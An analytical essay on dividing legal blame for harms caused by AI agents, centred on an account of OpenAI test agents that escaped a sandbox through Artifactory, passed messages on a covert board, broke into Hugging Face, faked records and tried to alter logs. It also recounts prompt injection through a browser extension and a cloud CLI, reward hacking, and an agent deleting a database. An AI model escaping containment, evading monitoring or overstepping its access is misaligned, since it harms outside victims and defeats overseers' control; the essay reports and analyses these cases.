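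Users cannot always tell when a tool lets someone else control their agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research showing that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, because the agent did not check whether a click came from a person. The risk was greater if the user had let the agent act without asking. A person who installs a shopping extension has no reason to think it could open their email, so Anthropic would be more to blame for such a leak than the user, but less than whoever wrote the malicious extension.

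Reviewing the tool's maker would not always help either. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool had returned text telling customers' agents to hand over details of the user's computer and the agents' own instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer who found the text sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. If one had, its user would have done nothing wrong by trusting an official tool from a large provider. Alibaba Cloud would have been to blame because it wrote the instructions, whatever its reasons.

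## Who is to blame when one company fills every role?

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the models, set them up as agents, built the environment they worked in and given them their task. No attacker had hijacked the agents, and no customer had given them too much freedom. OpenAI was the lab, the scaffold builder, the deployer and the user at once, so it could not blame another company in any of those roles. Blame could still fall on people inside OpenAI, the maker of software it relied on, or Hugging Face itself.

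### From a missing file to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access. It switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from attempting dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the harmful activity came from a model OpenAI used only for internal research, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, also took part.

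Some of the test's tasks may be impossible. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says that the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

Two OpenAI staff members told a security conference that the breach traced back to 7 May, Fortune (2026) reported. That month an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Artifactory is a program made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as an improvised message board. On 26 May agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they took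 administrator control of the program.

OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. They found access keys that Hugging Face's users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these keys and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its live service. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials and some internal data.

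The outside evaluator METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, while California says it lasted roughly two and a half. The longer figure probably counts from when the agents reached the internet, and the shorter one from when they first got into Hugging Face's systems.

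Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

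According to California, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI's report says its own alert led to the discovery. Both accounts may be partly right, since the alert exposed the agents and the exchange with Hugging Face identified the victim. Either way, OpenAI did not begin investigating the agents behind the attack until six days after the attack ended.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

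California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and misleading business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Because the suit is mainly about OpenAI's conduct rather than compensation for Hugging Face, the court may never have to decide how much of Hugging Face's loss OpenAI should bear.

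The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

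No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 incidents is alarming, but it supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable only to the extent that the incidents came before it and OpenAI knew of them at the time. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission. He complained in September that the company acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but would not describe or count it.

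OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since the attack. His reply may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it does not help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have expected it too. American courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find the whole industry careless.

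On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which lists Irreplaceable Education Fund as the first plaintiff, asks for a court order against all five companies. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks in September, and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

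Bonta told reporters that he rejected passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI does not blame the machines in its reply to the suit either, and some laws now bar companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

### Did the warnings make the attack foreseeable?

Yao's objection, that general foreseeability cannot divide the fault among the lab, the builder and the user, is much weaker when one company fills all three roles. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, with the models' usual safeguards switched off. It did not need a specific warning to realise that the models might break into the wrong system.

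Specific warnings still matter because they can show which precaution OpenAI should have taken and when. The table is based on OpenAI's own account of what its staff noticed before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report describes no response |
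| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

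Casar wrote that OpenAI allowed its evaluations to continue after each warning. This is a fair description of OpenAI's decision on 27 June, which Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is less fair for 5 July because, before resuming testing, OpenAI removed the agents' access and closed the route they had used.

The decision on 27 June is easier to excuse. A hacking test produces activity that looks suspicious, so a responder might reasonably have assumed the alert was part of the test. But the responders had also discovered that agents were exchanging messages through a service meant for something else, which was not part of the test.

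By 5 July OpenAI knew of a much more specific danger, because agents had found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to take control of the service. OpenAI closed that flaw, which would be a sensible response to an ordinary software fault. But these agents had shown that they could find new flaws, so OpenAI should have expected them to look for another. It could have kept the tests switched off until it had a barrier that did not depend on Artifactory. Instead it restarted them, and within about a day the agents found another way through the same program.

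None of these warnings indicated that the agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had used exposed keys on Hugging Face in May, but its report does not indicate that staff knew this at the time. If they did not, the May activity could not have warned them, although it may show that somebody should have been watching. The precaution would have been the same whichever company was at risk, so the attack was specifically foreseeable by 7 July in the sense that matters for blame, even if nobody could have named the victim.

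OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. It must also have received many alerts that turned out to be false alarms, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the May observations when assigning blame. Those false alarms are a much weaker excuse for the July restart, because OpenAI had confirmed the takeover by then.

Casar also points out that the agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. If they had succeeded, OpenAI could have argued that its staff had no way to know what the agents were doing. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, so the evidence was available.

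### What OpenAI could have prevented

OpenAI has a good reason to run dangerous tests, because a lab that doesn't know how well its model can hack cannot choose suitable safeguards before releasing it. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them. An indefinite halt would have a real downside if OpenAI kept releasing models without the information the tests provide. But before the attack, a shorter pause would have been enough to check the sandbox for another way out.

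The purpose of the test also justifies switching off only some safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would have ruined the measurement, but monitoring the agents and separating them from the internet would not. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that checks the reasoning models write out as they work, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already monitored its internal coding agents this way but had focused less on research and testing. Like Railway and Salesforce, it had a useful precaution but had not extended it to where the harm began.

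It is easier to design a monitor that would have caught a known incident than one that will catch the next incident. An alert also prevents nothing if staff let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. Still, stronger monitoring would have given them more evidence and a better chance to stop the agents in time.

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest another precaution, which is to include instructions to stay within bounds. Running the models with the scaffold and system prompt from its commercial coding product could cut the rate at which they compromised systems outside the test to less than 1% of the original. Such instructions might make a model try less hard at the test, so OpenAI would have to check that they did not distort the result, but if they didn't, it had little reason to leave them out.

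As the lab, OpenAI had also trained some of this behaviour into the model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach it and copied it exactly, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI's later review found that, as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more often and shared more with one another through channels they were not supposed to use.

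OpenAI apparently recognised these trends only after the attack. But it had been studying reward hacking for about a decade, so it knew that a model can earn its reward without doing the task as intended. Aristotle's point about careless ignorance applies here, since a lab that knows of this tendency and trains a model to be unusually persistent has good reason to check what else the training rewards.

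### Dividing the blame inside OpenAI

Hugging Face can hold OpenAI responsible as a company, so it has no reason to care which employee made which decision. American law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so OpenAI cannot escape blame by arguing that one team didn't know what another knew.

That gap matters a great deal for individual employees. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that during the repairs on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand its significance. Those leaders may have underestimated what the agents could do together. They deserve less blame for the restart than if they had known everything, but somebody was responsible for getting such information to them.

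The on-call staff who let the test continue are easy to blame, like the engineer at Amazon. OpenAI's later fixes suggest that these staff were working under a poor system. The company has promised clearer rules on who can pause a test and is building tools to stop tests quickly. In June, responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Only managers could make that change for the whole company, and they could have made it earlier.

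The state attorneys general cited press reports that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several fast-moving tests at once. They also cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Casar says no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied the disconnections. If staff did struggle to keep up, more blame belongs to the managers who decided how many tests to run with how many staff. If monitoring was disconnected, it matters whether a person or an agent did it, and whether anyone investigated.

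The people who approved the restart on 7 July are harder to defend than the responders, because they had more evidence and more time. OpenAI's report does not name them. Outsiders don't know what each person had read, so they can judge the decision but not the people who made it.

### The software maker and the victim

The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, so JFrog helped cause the attack. Casar criticised the security of both OpenAI and the third-party software it relied on. Makers of widely used software should expect intruders to look for weaknesses in it, and JFrog may deserve some blame if ordinary testing would have found these flaws.

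JFrog's share of the blame should still be small. It made Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages, and OpenAI chose to use it as part of a barrier around agents that were good at finding security flaws. OpenAI also gave many of those agents the same credential, which was enough for them to set up the first message board. Unlike Railway, JFrog had no control over the running service, because OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory. JFrog received its first report of a flaw from OpenAI on 6 July, only two days before the agents got out again.

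Hugging Face had its own security flaws, which a human criminal could also have exploited. Its servers process files that strangers upload, so it has to expect hostile ones. The agents also found 14 working user keys in one public dataset on its platform. The users who exposed them were careless, but Hugging Face could perhaps have searched public datasets for such keys and cancelled any it found. Any customers who suffered a loss could reasonably complain to Hugging Face as well as to OpenAI.

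That does not greatly reduce OpenAI's blame. California argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. This goes slightly too far, since any online company has to guard against ordinary hackers. But it would be unreasonable to expect Hugging Face to prepare for hundreds of cooperating agents that OpenAI could have contained. OpenAI's own report describes the agents as capable of attacking "hardened production environments", which would weaken any claim that Hugging Face was careless. Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

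### Escapes at other labs

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early August Anthropic's models had also escaped testing and entered other organisations' systems. This supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. After that summer, any lab running such tests would find it very hard to call an escape unexpected. Another lab's accident is still only a general warning, though, whereas the takeover of Artifactory showed OpenAI that its own sandbox had a hole.

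The suit against the five companies also cites news reports of other incidents. It alleges that agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. According to the headlines it cites, those were OpenAI's agents, while Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police and accessed Georgia's vote counts behind a paywall. If Anthropic was running its own tests at the time, it filled the same roles as OpenAI did. If a customer had set the task, the customer and any outside scaffold builder would also have to answer for their own decisions.

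Better security might have protected the database or the vote counts, as it might have protected Hugging Face. It would have been much harder for the police to prevent the false tip, because a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. If the allegation is true, the blame for the false tip belongs almost entirely to those who trained the agent, set its task and let it send messages to the outside world.

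## How does tort law divide the loss?

OpenAI filled so many roles in the Hugging Face attack that few other companies could share the blame. Most agents involve several companies, so a victim who wants compensation must choose whom to sue, and a court may have to split the loss. These cases fall mainly under tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm to others even without a contract between them. A court first decides which parties are liable, and then how much each pays.

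The rules below are mainly American and vary by state. Courts have so far applied them to few AI systems and to hardly any agents.

### Negligence

Any of the parties can be liable for negligence, because it depends on how carefully each one behaved and not on its role. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, that the breach and the harm are closely enough linked in law, and that the victim suffered damage. PocketOS could bring such a claim against Railway for erasing a volume immediately, against Cursor for running the command without asking, and against Anthropic for releasing a model that sometimes used credentials nobody had given it. Each could reply that PocketOS had been careless with its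 backups.

A court may decide whether a party took enough care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk, as Judge Hand did. The law firm FKKS expects courts to consider how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people in charge and responded to incidents. It adds that the standard will rise as good practice develops, so running an agent with little oversight may look reasonable today but negligent in a few years.

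The duty requirement will probably protect few of the companies behind an agent. The most useful ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on a chatbot app called Character A.I. The defendants, who included Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, argued that they owed the boy no duty because they had no special relationship with him. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and can control it. The court, which had to assume at this early stage that Garcia's allegations were true, found that she had alleged enough to meet that test.

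The Florida test combines the general kind of foreseeability that Lior favours with a form of control. The lab and the builder of an agent would probably both meet it, so the existence of a duty does little to divide the loss between them.

Proving which party was careless is harder. Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside an AI system, because they can infer fault from an event such as an autonomous car running a red light. That works well when one company is responsible for the whole car. A deleted database is good evidence that something went wrong, but the cause could be a model prone to risky actions, a scaffold that lacked a necessary confirmation step, or a user who had turned off the confirmation prompts.

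Mukherjee and Chang argue that tort law expects harm to come either from a tool that a person controls or from a person who is liable in their own right, and that an agent is neither. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Herbosch is less worried, and compares the difficulty of tracing harm to an AI system with medical malpractice cases, in which courts already deal with uncertainty about how a treatment affected a patient.

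Herbosch seems closer to the truth about negligence. Courts in copyright cases look for someone who chose to copy, and the agent's independence can hide that choice. A negligence claim needs only an earlier careless decision, such as letting an agent create other agents without limit.

### Product liability for design and missing warnings

Product liability applies to companies that make or sell a defective product. According to FKKS, a victim might argue, for example, that an agent's design lacked guardrails, did not require a person's approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. A court would then consider whether a safer design was feasible. The scaffold builder is the natural target of such a claim because it designs the permissions and prompts.

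Product liability law developed around physical goods, so a software company can argue that it provides a service and not a product, as the defendants did in Garcia's case. The court decided that the app was a product for her claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. It cited a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver who hit him.

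That distinction should fit claims about agents better than claims about chatbots, because a missing confirmation step is part of the software's design and a deletion does not express an idea. Railway would have a better argument that it provides a service, because its business is storing other people's data.

A claim over missing warnings often fails on causation. The Florida court said that people who did not read a product's warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot blame their injury on a failure to warn. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Cursor would struggle to bring this claim against Anthropic, whose system card had warned about Opus 4.6's behaviour with credentials. PocketOS would have a better chance, since few customers of a coding tool read the lab's safety report.

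Anthropic might answer PocketOS with a rule from prescription drug cases, under which a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. Yao applies this idea to AI systems made for lawyers, clinicians and other professionals. If courts extended it to scaffold builders, a lab could meet its duty by clearly warning the builders, who would have to warn their own customers. A few lines in a long system card may not be clear enough.

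### When is a lab liable for another company's product?

A lab that supplies a model to a scaffold builder resembles a company that makes parts for a carmaker. Under the component-parts rule, as the Florida court stated it, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

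Google did not make the Character A.I. app. The founders of Character Technologies developed language models at Google before they left in November 2021, and Google later supplied their company with computing services. Google argued that none of its technology went into the app and that it took no substantial part in any integration.

The court let the claim against Google proceed. It agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. These allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as a component manufacturer. The court contrasted an earlier case in which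 a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not amount to substantial participation.

The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. She relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of its earlier model, and on computing services that Google had adapted to the company's needs.

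Google strongly disagreed with the decision, and its spokesman said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar agreements with other families. The ruling therefore shows that a claim against a model's alleged supplier can survive an early challenge, but not that it would win.

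A typical lab is less involved with its customers than Google allegedly was. If it offers the same model to any builder that pays, it looks more like the seat maker, and a victim would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective. Anthropic's warnings about Opus 4.6 would help a victim prove this. Anthropic could reply that all models make mistakes and that a competent builder guards against them.

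A lab that helps a builder tune the model, write the system prompt and choose the tools would be easier to hold liable. The rule might therefore lead a cautious lab to withhold advice about its model's weaknesses, even though builders need it.

### Employer-style liability

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot be an employee in this sense. The reasoning in two cases nevertheless comes close to this rule.

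In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. As FKKS explains, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal found that the airline itself had been careless, so this was not vicarious liability. The practical effect is similar, because a deployer will find it hard to blame its software for misinforming a customer.

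In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. The theory was that Workday was the employers' "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. FKKS considers the case significant because it suggests that a vendor can be directly liable, not only the company that uses its software. But the claims concern discrimination and the court did not finally decide them, so the case may be of little help to someone whose files an AI agent deleted.

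Nguyen and colleagues describe a policy argument for treating an agent's mistakes like an employee's. If a company must pay for a clerk's mistakes but not for those of an agent doing the same job, it has an extra reason to replace the clerk. The argument is persuasive when applied to companies that use agents in their business, but much less so when applied to William Baude, who was not running a workforce when he asked an agent to renumber his lecture notes.

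### The economic loss rule

Many agent failures cost money without injuring anyone or damaging anything physical. In most American states, the economic loss rule usually prevents a party that has suffered only financial loss, such as lost sales, from recovering it in negligence or product liability. That party has to rely on its contract, if it has one. The usual justification is that businesses can agree in advance who will bear such losses. Courts also worry that, without the rule, one mistake could make a company liable to a very long chain of people who lost income. States recognise different exceptions, such as for some careless advice that the victim relied on.

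The rule could defeat much of PocketOS's claim before a court considered anyone's fault. PocketOS was a customer of Railway and Cursor, so a court might limit it to the remedies their terms allow. PocketOS could argue that the database was its property and that the deletion destroyed it, which might take the claim outside the rule. American courts disagree on whether data count as property for this purpose.

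The car rental firms would be in an even weaker position. They lost bookings and working time, and their contracts were with PocketOS, not with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Even if Railway deserves the largest share of the blame for the deletion, the firms may have no way to recover their losses from it.

The rule would not affect a claim like Garcia's, which concerned a death, and defamation law separately protects a reputation like Scott Shambaugh's. Herbosch points out that studies of AI liability often concentrate on cars and medicine, and therefore on physical harm, although these are a small fraction of AI's uses. The studies' conclusions may not hold for agents that handle files and payments.

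### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose a claim gets past these obstacles, in a case where an agent destroyed data worth $100,000 and the court treats the data as property. The jury finds the victim, who was also the user, 30% at fault for giving the agent a broad credential. It finds the scaffold builder 40% at fault for leaving out a confirmation step, the tool provider 20% for making the deletion permanent, and the lab 10% for a model that deleted the data without checking with the user.

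Most states apply comparative fault, which reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault. The victim recovers $70,000, of which the builder pays $40,000, the tool provider $20,000 and the lab $10,000. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is at fault at all recovers nothing.

Many states that use comparative fault also bar victims from recovering anything if their share of the fault reaches a set limit, usually 50% or 51%. This victim would still receive $70,000. But with a limit of 50%, a victim who is 49% at fault recovers $51,000 and one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, so an argument over whether the user should have read one more prompt could decide the whole claim.

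The builder in the example may well be a small startup. If it is insolvent, the result depends on who bears the share it cannot pay.

| Rule | Lab pays | Tool provider pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Missing share spread in proportion to fault | $16,667 | $33,333 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $23,333 | $46,667 | $70,000 |

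Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim does not recover the builder's unpaid $40,000. When a court divides that $40,000 among everyone else at fault, including the victim, the victim bears $20,000 because half of the remaining fault is the victim's.

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full $70,000 from either solvent defendant. If the victim chooses the lab, it first pays seven times its own share and then has to recover what it can from the tool provider. The table assumes that the two divide the builder's share in proportion to fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which a court divided a share this way, so that two defendants' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

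Pennsylvania's courts justify joint and several liability by saying that a defendant at fault, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the risk that someone else cannot pay. That is a good reason to protect the car rental firms, but it is weaker in this example because the victim was three times as much at fault as the lab. Spreading the missing share seems fairer here, since it treats the victim's carelessness like everyone else's.

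Joint and several liability could also make a rich lab the guarantor of every careless startup that builds on its model. The lab would then have a reason to check how builders use the model, but it would pay for many decisions it did not make. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower exception that would impose joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They propose it partly because jurors who cannot assign fault to the AI sometimes shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

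### Adding an employee's share to the employer's

Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault is large enough. Whether a company reaches that threshold can depend on whether other people's fault is counted as its own, as in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021).

A Philadelphia union gave a car to an employee, Tina Johnson, who was on call at all hours. In October 2014 her husband, Cleveland, drove it while drunk and without a valid licence, and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, who suffered permanent brain injuries. The jury awarded Spencer almost $13 million and found Cleveland Johnson 36% at fault, Tina Johnson 19% and the union 45%. Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless that share is at least 60%. The trial judge therefore ordered the union to pay 45% of the award,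 or about $5.8 million.

The Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that the jury's verdict made the union vicariously liable for Tina Johnson's negligence, so her 19% should be added to the union's 45%, for a total of 64%. Spencer could therefore collect the whole award from the union.

The same addition would apply to a company whose employee misused an agent. After the Kiro outage, a blameless customer with a valid claim would not have had to settle whether the engineer or Amazon's access rules were more to blame, because Amazon would be liable for both. When one company fills two roles, its shares are also added together. If the builder in the invented example had also been the tool provider, as Replit was, its combined share would have been exactly 60%, enough to make it liable in Pennsylvania for the full $70,000.

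The jury assigned a larger percentage of the fault to the union than to the drunk driver. The union had no written policy on the use of its cars and no formal way to find out who was driving them. A jury might similarly judge a deployer that gave an agent powerful credentials and then hardly checked what the agent did with them.

The decision's authority is not fully settled. The judge had told the jury to consider whether Tina Johnson was acting within her employment, but the verdict form did not ask for a specific answer, and the Superior Court resolved that ambiguity in Spencer's favor. It added that the Fair Share Act does not apply when the victim is blameless. *Reshaping Applicability of the Pennsylvania Fair Share Act*, an article by the law firm Marshall Dennehey, calls this passage arguably a side remark but notes that the state's courts have treated it as binding. If they are right,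 the client whose tax file leaked could collect full damages from any one defendant in Pennsylvania, while the careless user in the invented example could not. According to another law firm, Duane Morris, the state's Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a court can impose vicarious liability without an individual finding.

### Yao's three kinds of failure

Apportionment rules convert percentages of fault into damages, but they give a jury little help in choosing the percentages. Yao tries to help by classifying the harmful step as tool use, joint planning or drift. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained shared action by how people's plans fit together. Yao argues that users often behave as if an agent shares a plan with them, but does not think it really does.

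| Kind of step | What happens | Legal model | Who tends to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user controls every step | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, agent acts | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The companies that let the agent take a risky step, and the user if they knowingly approved it |
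| Joint planning, person acts | The agent gives advice and a person follows it | A professional who relies on a consultant | The person, if the system made its uncertainty clear; otherwise the developer |
| Drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer |

Yao uses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as an example of a person following advice. A judge sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT invented. Yao would put the main fault on a lawyer who ignored a label marking the citations as unverified. If the software had presented the citations as real decisions it had retrieved, its developer might share the liability.

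Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot, based on the allegations in Garcia's case, that gradually begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for anything like it. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

In Yao's scheme, the PocketOS deletion belongs under joint planning, because the agent deleted the volume to clear an error that was holding up its task, and so as a means to the user's goal. The agent also could not undo the deletion, and nobody confirmed it first. Yao's approach would therefore place most of the fault on the companies and little on the user, which seems right.

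Yao's approach, however, does not divide that fault between Anthropic, Cursor and Railway. Yao often refers to "the developer" or lists the developer, tool provider and deployer together, so a jury would still have to choose each company's percentage without guidance. The approach also depends on finding the harmful step in a log. PocketOS's failure to keep a recent backup explains much of its loss, but that failure does not appear in the agent's log.

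The boundary of drift causes more trouble. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Because the attack served the assigned goal, Yao's rule would class it as joint planning rather than drift, even though hardly anyone would call it part of a shared plan. The agent at the Australian gym also cancelled a stranger's booking to get what its user wanted. In most of the documented cases, agents went too far in pursuing a goal they had been given, so drift, which carries the heaviest liability for developers, might cover few of the worst failures.

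Other cases could fall on either side. Yao treats the attack on Scott Shambaugh as partly joint planning and partly drift. A lawyer could describe the blog post as a way to get the agent's code accepted or as the pursuit of a new goal, revenge, and the choice would help to decide whether a victim had to prove carelessness. The agent's own statements about its goals may not settle which description is right, as the PocketOS confession showed. When the log is missing or incomplete, Yao sensibly proposes that courts should draw conclusions against whoever controlled it.

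The comparison with a wayward employee is also incomplete. An employer may escape liability for an employee who goes off on private business, but the victim can still sue the employee. An agent cannot be sued, so the comparison explains why the user should not pay but gives no reason to make the developer pay instead. Yao needs product liability to hold the developer responsible, and it is uncertain whether software is a product. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

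### Strict liability or negligence?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, although a product liability claim normally still requires a defect. The EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues found no American state that had adopted it for AI products.

Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court made a classic argument for strict liability in 1944, when he wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A stricter rule also finds support in Lior's view that ordinary negligence is a poor measure of liability for AI and that labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility.

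Ryan Calo, who doubts that American courts will go that far, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But for now, victims must show what reasonable care required while the industry is still working that out.

One economic argument against strict liability is that it can make customers less careful. In the earlier example of a file-managing agent with an expected loss of $500, it was worth spending $50 on a narrower credential. If the companies had to pay for every loss, the customer would save nothing by spending the $50 and would probably leave the credential broad. A court could reduce a careless customer's award, but it would then have to investigate how careful the customer had been, which would make the claim slower and less certain.

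Herbosch makes a broader economic case against special rules for AI, which he thinks largely resembles other products. He argues that when much of an AI system's benefit goes to people other than its provider, a provider that pays for all the harm may offer less of a useful service than society would want. Yet he would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability, so even on his view a lab could sometimes be liable without being careless.

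The argument about careless customers has little force when the victim is a stranger. The person who lost a place in the gym class could not limit the agent's access and gained nothing from its use. Strict liability is easier to defend for such victims than for customers who chose the agent and control what it can access. The lab and the builder could still dispute how much each of them owes.

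## What do new statutes and contracts change?

Judges made most of the tort rules that apply to agents, and legislatures can change them. California, Colorado and the European Union have each passed a law that affects who pays when AI causes harm. None of these laws divides an ordinary loss among a lab, a scaffold builder and a user. Companies also allocate losses among themselves by contract, usually long before an agent does any damage.

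### California rules out one defence

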